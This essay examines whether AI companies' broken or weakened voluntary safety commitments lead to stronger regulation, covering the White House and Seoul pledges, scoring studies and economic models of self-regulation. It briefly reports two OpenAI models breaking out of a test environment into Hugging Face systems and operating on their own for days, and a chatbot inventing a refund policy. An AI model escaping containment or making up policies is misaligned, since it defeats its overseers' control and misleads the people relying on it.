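# Do early failures of AI companies' voluntary commitments lead to better regulation?

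## The commitments, the ways they fail, and the possible results

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, not required by law, to restrain or monitor itself. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many such commitments to the US government, at an international summit, and in policies on their own websites. These commitments are a form of self-regulation, in which an industry or company writes and enforces its own rules. Banks, online platforms and biologists tried self-regulation long before AI companies did, with mixed results. Several of the AI companies' promises failed early, when the failures still did little direct harm.

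It is an open question whether such early failures do any good. On an optimistic view, they do little harm and teach legislators that a company's word is not enough while there is still time to write a law. On a more pessimistic view, by the time a promise fails, it has already kept a law off the agenda, and the public then ignores the failure or accepts another promise. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a 2023 post for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien left open whether the first large set of AI promises would become "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

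### What the companies promised

The Biden administration announced that first set on 21 July 2023, with eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

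The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) groups the promises under safety, security and trust. For safety, the companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find faults (red-teaming), paying particular attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks and to whether a model can copy itself. They also promised to share what they learned about dangers with one another and with governments. For security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reward outsiders who report flaws. For trust, they promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do, study social risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

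The detailed wording narrowed the commitments considerably. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading systems of the day. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the wording for the September group changed to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Ee and O'Brien also noticed that the companies promised to test their models but not to stop a release if the results were bad, and that they settled nothing about when a company may put a model's weights online for anyone to download.

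The White House described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the commitments. The temporary commitments therefore outlasted one of the binding measures they were supposed to lead to.

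Companies also began to publish safety frameworks, which state which dangerous abilities a company tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect on 19 September that year, sorts models into levels by how dangerous their abilities are. The levels are based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs, and each one requires a set of precautions for storing and releasing the model. Tests during training are meant to show when a model is nearing the next level. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if a model reached a level before the precautions for it were in place.

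The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 turned this practice into an international pledge. The sixteen original signatories included Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. Each pledged in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to name thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and a company that could not keep a model's risk below them would not develop or deploy the model. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and could later change their approach if they publicly explained the change. By December 2025, four more companies had joined and twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements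 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

### How the promises fail

A breach is conduct that contradicts a commitment while the commitment still stands. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and gave itself until 10 May to finish it. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that xAI missed that deadline, citing The Midas Project, a watchdog group. xAI published a final version later. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed four of the sixteen original Seoul signatories as having no framework: Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute.

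Commitments with deadlines are unusually easy to judge. In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of violating its safety commitments when it released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, traced the dispute to a late safety report. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers had checked the model. The lawmakers asked the company to set a timetable for such reports. The Seoul text has no timetable, which is probably why both sides could claim to be right.

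Weakening means openly changing or withdrawing a commitment so that later conduct no longer contradicts it. In 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, its contract with the US Department of Defense, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a notice from the US privacy group EPIC. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that Google deleted those promises on 4 February 2025, so a weapons contract after that date would not break them. Not every revision is a weakening. Anthropic warned in its first policy that it was "building the airplane while flying it" and would have to correct course. Whether its February 2026 rewrite of the policy was a correction or a retreat is discussed later.

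Some promises take the form of a body that is supposed to watch the company, and the body may collapse. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, announced such a council for Google on 26 March 2019. Nine days later Google added a note to the same page: the council could not "function as we wanted", and the company was ending it. (The fight over OpenAI's board in November 2023 was a far bigger affair of the same family.)

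These failures were all low-stakes, meaning that their direct harm was small and reversible compared with the harm the commitments were meant to prevent. Anthropic wrote its policy to prevent catastrophes on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a late framework does little direct harm by comparison. However, the label covers only visible harm. A late safety report may concern a dangerous model, and outsiders cannot tell until they read it.

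Writers on AI risk often speak of "warning shots" or "warning signs" instead. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of cases from other technologies by the research group AI Impacts, gives several rival definitions, one of which counts any event that increases concern about a catastrophic risk. That definition is awkward here because it makes warning signs raise concern by definition, whereas defining them by harm leaves open whether anybody notices.

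A broken promise also differs from an accident that no promise covered. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, describes how a tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on a refund policy its chatbot invented. Air Canada had signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, and ordinary law dealt with the matter. A breach is evidence about the company and whether governments can leave it to police itself, whereas an accident like this is evidence about the technology, so a legislature may respond to it with a narrow safety rule and leave self-regulation otherwise alone. Most of the historical writing on how failures produce laws concerns accidents, often deadly ones, so it only partly applies to broken promises.

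### What can follow, and what would count as better

Governments respond to failures in very different ways. *Policy Shock*, a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes a range that runs from cosmetic measures that mask inaction to new institutions and tighter standards. For a failed voluntary commitment five results seem possible, and more than one can occur at once:

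- A stronger law. A legislature or regulator turns the promise into a duty, or imposes a different one.
- Cynicism. People notice the failure and conclude that neither companies nor governments will keep their word, so they stop asking for rules.
- A repaired voluntary scheme. The promise stays voluntary but gains something it lacked, such as an inspector. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, US reactor operators set up and paid for an institute to inspect their own plants.
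- A new promise in place of the old one.
- Nothing.

Another voluntary promise is easy to mistake for progress. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had reportedly not done so. The Seoul commitments came the next month. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that when a journalist asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, given the trouble over access, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The Seoul commitments added things that Bletchley lacked, most importantly the thresholds, but they gave nobody the power to require the testing.

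Whether governance has improved depends on who is covered, whether the duty is binding, whether anyone enforces it, and whether it fits the risk. The White House commitments set a low baseline. They covered only the companies that chose to sign, and they were not binding. Wang and colleagues found that the government had created no mechanism to monitor the signatories, and when the researchers checked the public record themselves, they gave the companies an average score of 53%. Some of the commitments also fit the risk poorly. Companies with quite different businesses made identical promises, and some that largely do not develop models pledged to protect model weights. The companies' own frameworks are no better enforced. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, in ways that some observers regarded as weakening it, no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences,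 according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of current AI governance schemes.

A law can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it may require every developer in a country to file a report that no official reads. Fit is perhaps the easiest measure to forget, since the public does not always direct its alarm at what caused it. AI Impacts connects the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, with a sharp rise in European opposition to genetically modified organisms and the de facto EU moratorium that followed. Dolly had harmed nobody, and AI Impacts rates the event's relevance to the dispute as low.

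### The problem of proof

Disasters and scandals are widely thought to lead to regulation. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the US drug law of 1938, calls this idea a commonplace among scholars, and Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) cite an extensive literature on it in *Recalibrating risk*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, likewise says that many industries introduced rigorous third-party oversight only after serious incidents.

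The pattern may look stronger than it is, because a law that follows a failure may have been coming anyway. AI Impacts concludes that Three Mile Island, a famous turning point for nuclear power, reinforced safety regulation that was already increasing. The US had founded its Nuclear Regulatory Commission four years earlier, and utilities had already cancelled many planned plants. This problem is acute for AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before the White House commitments, so breaches of those commitments can't explain why Europe has such a law. The White House called the promises a "bridge to government action" on the day the second group of companies signed. If Congress had passed a law soon afterwards, either the failure of the promises or this existing plan could have explained it.

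Histories also mostly leave out scandals that led to no new law, so a collection of well-known cases will overstate how often failures lead to regulation. And laws sometimes pass without a catastrophe. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself mentions the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, which industry leaders championed because they thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards.

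Even when a failure matters, it may be only one of several causes. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay by an AI safety advocate, describes how the release of ChatGPT changed the advocate's sense of urgency, and attributes most of the change to years of earlier thinking, with the release only as the trigger. The essay argues that other warnings had little effect because even the experts disagreed about what was happening. This is one person's testimony, but it suggests looking at what was already in place before a failure as well as at what came after.

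Every case therefore has to answer three questions:

1. What failed?
2. What changed?
3. What would probably have happened otherwise?

The 1938 drug law shows how much the last of these can affect how a case should be read. In 1937 a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in the United States, and the next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies have needed approval before selling a new drug ever since that disaster. But Senator Royal Copeland had introduced the first version of the bill in 1933, and Cavers writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that during the five years of argument there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some new law would pass. Its supporters were fighting to stop Congress from passing a gutted one. By 1937 they had resolved most of the disagreements, but the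 bill was stuck. The deaths "hastened final enactment", according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article in the US drug regulator's magazine.

Without the elixir disaster, Americans would probably still have got a new drug law, but later and perhaps in a weaker form. The disaster was an accident rather than a broken commitment, and it killed more than a hundred people. A missed deadline or a deleted pledge does much less to help a stalled bill pass, so its effect will be harder to find.

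## How outsiders find out that a commitment was broken

AI companies can and do dispute that they have broken a promise, whereas nobody disputed in 1937 that Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed people. A breach that people cannot agree on gives a legislature little reason to act. For people to agree, the promise has to be precise enough to break, and outsiders have to be able to see what the company did. Somebody then has to compare the company's conduct with the promise, and people who did not already distrust the company have to accept the result.

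### Promises too vague to break

Companies can keep their White House promise to reward outsiders who report flaws by running a "bug bounty", which offers payment for such reports. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who found the wording so vague that even a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies". Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Outsiders who thought the promise was mainly about jailbreaks could not show that these companies had broken it.

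Even a detailed safety framework can be unclear about what it requires. OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, High and Critical, and lists the safeguards required at each. In February 2026, OpenAI released a programming model and said in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, which it had not done with any earlier model. The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of omitting required safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report had clarified it. According to OpenAI, the safeguards applied only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and its tests suggested that the model could not. OpenAI admitted that it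 had no definitive way to measure this ability.

OpenAI was therefore both interpreting its own promise and supplying the measurement that its interpretation depended on. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. California's attorney general, who enforces a state law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks, would not say whether an investigation was under way.

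Five months later, two newer OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly use the same defence for them. But people disputed whether the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project thought that on a plain reading they had (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). He added that OpenAI might be able to argue otherwise, because the definition refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and the models may not have exploited any of the most severe kind. OpenAI did not say whether the models had reached Critical, but it promised a technical report.

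### Conduct out of sight

Even a precise commitment does little good if only the company knows whether it was kept. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a report, but they can't see how it guards its model weights or how hard it tried to break its own model. Grant Fergusson of EPIC told Transformer that even when companies claim to have done comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders don't know the results or exactly what the companies tested for.

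Insiders sometimes reveal what companies don't disclose. A whistleblower told the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed through its safety tests of GPT-4o in a week, and leaked documents revealed the exit agreements that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign. But relying on insiders is a poor way to monitor commitments, because someone must be willing to take a personal risk.

Governments may know more than they tell the public. Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) tests new models by agreement with the companies, so it is the public body best placed to confirm that they allow early testing. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it their latest models before release. The minister would not say, replying that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such matters because of commercial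 and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Turning promises into scores

The White House commitments include no criteria for judging whether a company kept them, so Wang and colleagues had to write their own. They divided the eight commitments into 30 excerpts and wrote a yes-or-no criterion for each, which made 480 judgements across 16 companies. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every item separately, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

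Two people answering by coin toss would agree about half the time, so 76% agreement leaves a lot of disagreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of it to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. If two researchers working together read a promise differently this often, a company accused of breaking one can usually find a reading under which it kept the promise.

One indicator turns a vague promise into a score. In the White House text, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. The text lists this promise alongside safety research, privacy and the protection of children.

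1. The researchers separated the phrase from the rest of the list and made it an indicator of its own.
2. They decided what "empowering" would mean. The company had to name such a team explicitly, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.
3. For each company, they looked through its main documents and used an AI search engine to find anything it had done since the start of 2023 that might fit.
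4. They gave a one or a zero. Google and Inflection passed, because their documents described safety checks before launch and teams with the authority to block malicious users. Adobe had written about its AI ethics engineering team, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the company had empowered its trust and safety staff, so it got a zero. Anthropic and OpenAI also got zeros.
5. Each pass added one point out of 30, or 3.3 percentage points, to the company's total.

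The score is much clearer than the promise because the researchers added specifics that the promise lacked. The White House text did not require a company to name its team, and OpenAI could fairly reply that it had never promised to publish anything about one.

Companies averaged 52% overall in the published version of the study (another version gives the 53% mentioned earlier). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged about 45%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. The three indicators for this commitment were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. OpenAI, Anthropic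 and Microsoft each met two, and no company met all three.

A zero, however, means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish what they were doing, and a company may have good reason not to describe its security, since that could help a thief. The eleven zeros could therefore reflect secrecy rather than carelessness.

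Scores can also be too high. Watermarking had the best average, 92%, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and received the points automatically. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Meta got a passing score for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All sixteen companies got passing scores for reporting what their models can do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway.

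Public reporting is the one area where a company may break its commitment by publishing nothing. Only five of the sixteen companies had published tests of their leading model for severe risks. The other eleven did not necessarily break the promise, because it covered only models above a certain level of ability. The study's 480 judgements give a good picture of which companies document their conduct, but they do not establish any breach.

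Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise and require companies to report, for example six months after signing. Anthropic already has a web page that lists each of its commitments alongside what it has done about it. Governments can also check companies' conduct themselves, as Germany did when it had researchers measure how much illegal content online platforms deleted.

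### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, relies on expert judgement instead. Seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies in six areas. They used evidence on 37 indicators that the institute had collected up to 3 June from public material and a survey of the companies. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators. The institute published the average grades and kept individual ones confidential. The table shows the overall grades and three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for catastrophes such as losing control of its AI.

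| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | F |

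The reviewers used their own safety standards to judge the companies, so a bad grade does not imply a broken promise. DeepSeek, for example, was not among the original signatories in Seoul. But the Future of Life Institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving goalposts".

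The institute is not a neutral judge of the companies. A year earlier, its president, Max Tegmark, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and that only binding standards would work. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, so the reviewers knew less about them.

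Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model and can build in the safety controls they need. It added that a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone would also be a risk. This is a reasonable complaint about grades for built-in safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral, which had missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework, still needed the institute's advice to publish a full one in July 2026.

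Companies can dismiss their grades as the opinion of campaigners, but the finding about pause pledges is harder to dismiss because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks. The ranking also has some outside support, since Wang and colleagues used quite different methods and put the same three companies at the top. However, they gave OpenAI 83%, while the institute's panel gave it a C.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

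Even a single well-documented incident can be hard to judge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to all free users within days, without publishing a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests. On 3 April, according to TIME, Gemini's head of product said that the release was "experimental" and that a card would come with the full launch.

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported on 9 April that the lack of a report appeared to break promises Google had made to the White House, in Seoul and under a G7 code of conduct. Google told them that it had tested the model before release and would publish a report. It did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release,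 with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a longer account, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In July, the British government received a parliamentary question about its assessment of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that it welcomed Google's new safety framework, but she did not say whether Google had complied, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records another question that day about what the government was doing to make signatories keep their commitments. Clark repeated the expectation and mentioned ongoing discussions with developers.

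The public accusation against Google came from people with no power to enforce the commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) eventually gathered 63 signatures from members of the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, and its volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign. The letter demanded that Google set a timetable for safety reports, count any publicly accessible model as "deployed", and name the outside testers of every model.

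Along with its denial, Google told TIME that the testers included the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the institute had received the model only after its release. That timing was perhaps the most important fact in the dispute, and it took five months to become public.

Whether Google broke its word depends on the commitment. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment. The wording of that promise favours Google, since the company says it ran its own tests first, and signatories need to consider outside results only "as appropriate". PauseAI's other charge is stronger. Google had promised to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing its models, but for months it avoided direct questions about this. Still,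 that promise has no deadline, so by August Google could claim to have met it. The White House commitments help the critics somewhat more, because they call for the results of tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", which are most useful before people start using the model. On balance, Google seems to have defeated the obvious purpose of its promises, though it can arguably defend itself on their wording.

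Other companies have avoided their commitments in similar ways. Nolan reported that OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model".

PauseAI hoped that holding Google to account would help future AI regulation pass, but months before the letter, the British government had reportedly delayed its planned AI law to stay closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach. Google's conduct may still have improved. According to the parliamentary question of January 2026 in Parallel Parliament, Google DeepMind gave the AI Security Institute its next major model, Gemini 3, before release. The exchange doesn't indicate whether the letter had anything to do with this.

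### Why weakening is harder to condemn

Outsiders can spot a weakened commitment more easily than a broken one, because the company publishes the new text, but the weakening is harder to condemn. A critic who alleges a breach can point to what the company promised without having to argue that the promise was wise. Once the company has changed the promise, the critic has to argue that the old one was better, which means arguing about how dangerous the models are and how burdensome the precautions are. The company can answer that it has learned something since, and sometimes this is true.

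The Seoul text published by the UK government allows changes that a company explains, so a company that drops a safeguard and gives its reasons can present this as compliance. A critic might answer that only the company's approach may change, and that signatories must still refuse to deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. The text names nobody to settle this disagreement.

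Some of the four companies have changed their pause pledges to depend on what their competitors do, according to the Future of Life Institute. A serious argument for this condition is that a company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful rival. But the condition also makes the promise harder to break. Outsiders trying to prove a breach already had to know how dangerous the company's model was, and now they may also need to know about its rivals' models and precautions.

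A company that expects to miss a commitment therefore has a reason to rewrite it first. Calvin complained that OpenAI had neither admitted to departing from its plan nor updated the plan before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which implies that an update would have weakened his case. California's law makes the same distinction. Johnston told Nolan that it lets a company choose its own safety plan and go on "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

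## How a promise holds off a law, and what changes when it fails

A company that rewrites a promise before breaking it presumably thinks an exposed breach would harm it. Economists who study pollution have mostly assumed that this harm is political, because a binding law becomes more likely once people learn that a company's promise was empty. Their models were designed with factories in mind, but they also help to explain why any company would make a promise that nobody can enforce, and when it would keep it.

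### Promising under the threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) examines whether such agreements help or harm the environment. In their model, also set out in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), a regulator offers a polluter a deal, and the legislature may pass a law if they fail to agree. The polluter compares the cost of the deal with the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that it passes. If a law would cost 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, the polluter will accept a deal that costs up to 40.

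Segerson and Miceli found that with a single polluter, there is always some voluntary agreement that both the regulator and the polluter prefer to waiting to see whether a law passes. The polluter generally does more voluntarily when a law is more likely, and if the law is likely enough, it may even do as much as would be ideal for society. How much a company promises therefore depends on the threat of regulation, which is how likely companies think a binding law is if they do not restrain themselves.

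In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) trace the threat of a law to consumers, who must bear the cost of organising and lobbying for it. Companies can keep consumers out of politics by cleaning up enough that a campaign is no longer worth that cost. The researchers used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat, and found that companies reduced their releases of toxic chemicals when membership grew. The measure is imperfect because members can also put pressure on companies directly, for example by refusing to buy their products.

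Holding off a law is not necessarily bad for the public. Voluntary restraint can be more flexible and cheaper than a law, and it saves everybody the cost of a political fight. Maxwell and colleagues give conditions under which it leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. But in their model, companies have no reason to restrain themselves if campaigning is so expensive that consumers would never start.

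### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows when a company would keep its word. Suppose that a law would cost an AI company 100 and that restraining itself would cost 10. The law has a 40% chance of passing if the company promises nothing, and a 10% chance if it makes a promise that people trust. If people discover that the company has broken the promise, the chance rises to 30%. The company has three options:

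- **Promise nothing.** The expected cost is 40% of 100, which is 40.
- **Promise and comply.** The company pays 10 for restraint and faces a 10% chance of the law, which adds another 10. The total is 20.
- **Promise and cheat.** The company saves the cost of restraint. The law then costs it 10 on average if nobody finds out and 30 if somebody does. If *d* is the chance of detection, the expected cost is 10(1 − *d*) + 30*d*, or 10 + 20*d*.

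Complying is better for the company than promising nothing, but cheating is better still if 10 + 20*d* is less than 20, that is, if the chance of detection, *d*, is below one half. More generally, the company complies only if the chance of detection, multiplied by the increase in the chance of a law and by the cost of that law, is greater than the cost of restraint.

Even if detection is certain, cheating costs only 30, whereas promising nothing costs 40, so the company does better to make the promise whether or not it means to keep it. This result depends on exposure only partly undoing the promise's effect. If exposure raised the chance of a law to 60%, cheating would cost 10 + 50*d*, and it would be better than complying only if the chance of detection was below 20%. A company that did not want to comply would do better to promise nothing if its chance of being caught was above 60%. The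 size of the public's reaction to exposure therefore matters as much as the chance of detection.

The example also shows why a company might weaken a promise instead of breaking it. Suppose that openly dropping the restraint raises the chance of a law to only 15%, because critics find this harder to condemn than a broken promise. Weakening the promise then costs the company 15, which is less than complying, and less than cheating whenever the chance of detection is above one quarter. Better monitoring would lead this company to weaken its promise openly instead of cheating secretly, but it would not make the company comply.

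Now suppose the threat of regulation falls, so that the law has only a 10% chance of passing even without a promise. If the same proportions hold as before, the chance is 2.5% with a trusted promise and 7.5% after a breach is exposed.

| What the company does | Expected cost when the threat is 40% | Expected cost when the threat is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Promises nothing | 40 | 10 |
| Promises and complies | 20 | 12.5 |
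| Promises and cheats | 10 to 30, depending on detection | 2.5 to 7.5, depending on detection |

Complying now costs more than promising nothing, and more than cheating even when detection is certain. The exact proportions hardly matter, because even a promise that removed all risk of a law would cost 10 to keep, which is no better than promising nothing. But an empty promise still lowers the chance of a law for free. Companies may therefore still make promises under a weak threat, like the one from the US federal government in 2026, but the threat no longer gives them a reason to keep those promises.

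*Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, a review by Segerson (2018), cites several researchers who similarly argue that voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat of regulation. In a model from Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, companies restrain themselves to prevent regulation, and activists start and continue boycotts to make it more likely. On this view, campaigners who publicise a breach may want a law more than they want the company to comply.

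### Signing with no intention of complying

The early models mostly assumed that a company keeps any agreement it signs. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, dropped this assumption. In this model a regulator makes an agreement with a polluter, but only Congress can pass a law, and the polluter lobbies Congress. If the polluter breaks the agreement, the regulator's only sanction is to ask Congress for a law, which comes later. The polluter therefore complies only if

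cost of complying ≤ δ × (cost of the law + cost of lobbying Congress).

Here δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the polluter cares about future costs compared with present ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the law and the lobbying would together cost 100 today, and that δ is 0.8. If they are postponed, their cost to the polluter is equivalent to 80 today. The polluter will keep an agreement that costs 70. It will also sign one that costs 90, but then break it, because 80 is less than the cost of either complying or facing the law immediately.

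The polluter in Glachant's model will therefore sign any agreement. It signs a modest one because complying costs little, and a demanding one because it can delay the law by signing and then not comply. The regulator knows this but doesn't know how patient a particular polluter is, so it may ask for less than it would like to get something the polluter will actually do. So weak wording in a voluntary commitment does not prove that the companies outwitted the government.

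Lobbying weakens the law that Congress would pass, which makes the agreement look better in comparison. But that law is also the punishment for breaking the agreement, so weakening it gives the polluter less reason to comply. The published version of this work, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant, 2007), concludes that unenforceable agreements can be better for society than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the polluter nor the regulator heavily discounts the future. If the polluter is impatient, the agreement may only give it more time.

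### Why breadth mattered more than depth

All these models assume that promises make laws less likely. One way this can happen is the forestalling effect, in which a voluntary commitment reduces demand for a law while people believe in the commitment. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested for this effect in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Audubon, a US conservation group, helped them study the activists. Dana and Nadler (2019) report in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that the research covered six environmental issues, including a proposed ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

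The voluntary programmes in the experiments differed in depth (how much each company restrains itself) and breadth (how much of the industry takes part). Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Officials reacted this way as well as voters, which matters because officials can drop a proposal before the public hears about it.

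A summary of the research from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) reports the chance of "pro-regulatory domination", roughly the chance that the side that wants regulation prevails. This chance fell to 4% when a whole industry made deep promises, and still fell to 16% when the promises were shallow. Promises without broad participation reduced it only slightly. The summary concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective", where greenwashing means making a business look more environmentally friendly than it is.

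According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people care more about who takes part than about what the companies do because a promise by a whole industry looks like a true substitute for a law, which would also cover everyone. It is probably also easier to judge how many companies have signed than whether a safeguard is demanding, which takes some expertise.

Companies therefore have good reason to prefer a shallow promise that everybody signs. Kolcava (2022) points out in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* that such a promise protects the whole industry from political pressure without putting any company at a disadvantage to its rivals. The White House and Seoul commitments looked much like this, with many signatories and loose terms.

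If broad participation is the main reason promises reduce demand for a law, one prominent company's departure could revive that demand more than if all the signatories weakened their promises together. In the Stanford figures, replacing deep promises with shallow ones raises the chance of pro-regulatory domination from 4% to 16% as long as everybody stays in. Losing broad participation would return it almost to its level without any promises. Applying these figures to a single departure is an extrapolation, since an industry that has lost one member is still fairly broad, and the departure of a small company might go unnoticed. It also matters whether the company leaves publicly. The four Seoul signatories that still had no safety framework in late 2025 had not withdrawn, so the list of signatories had not shrunk.

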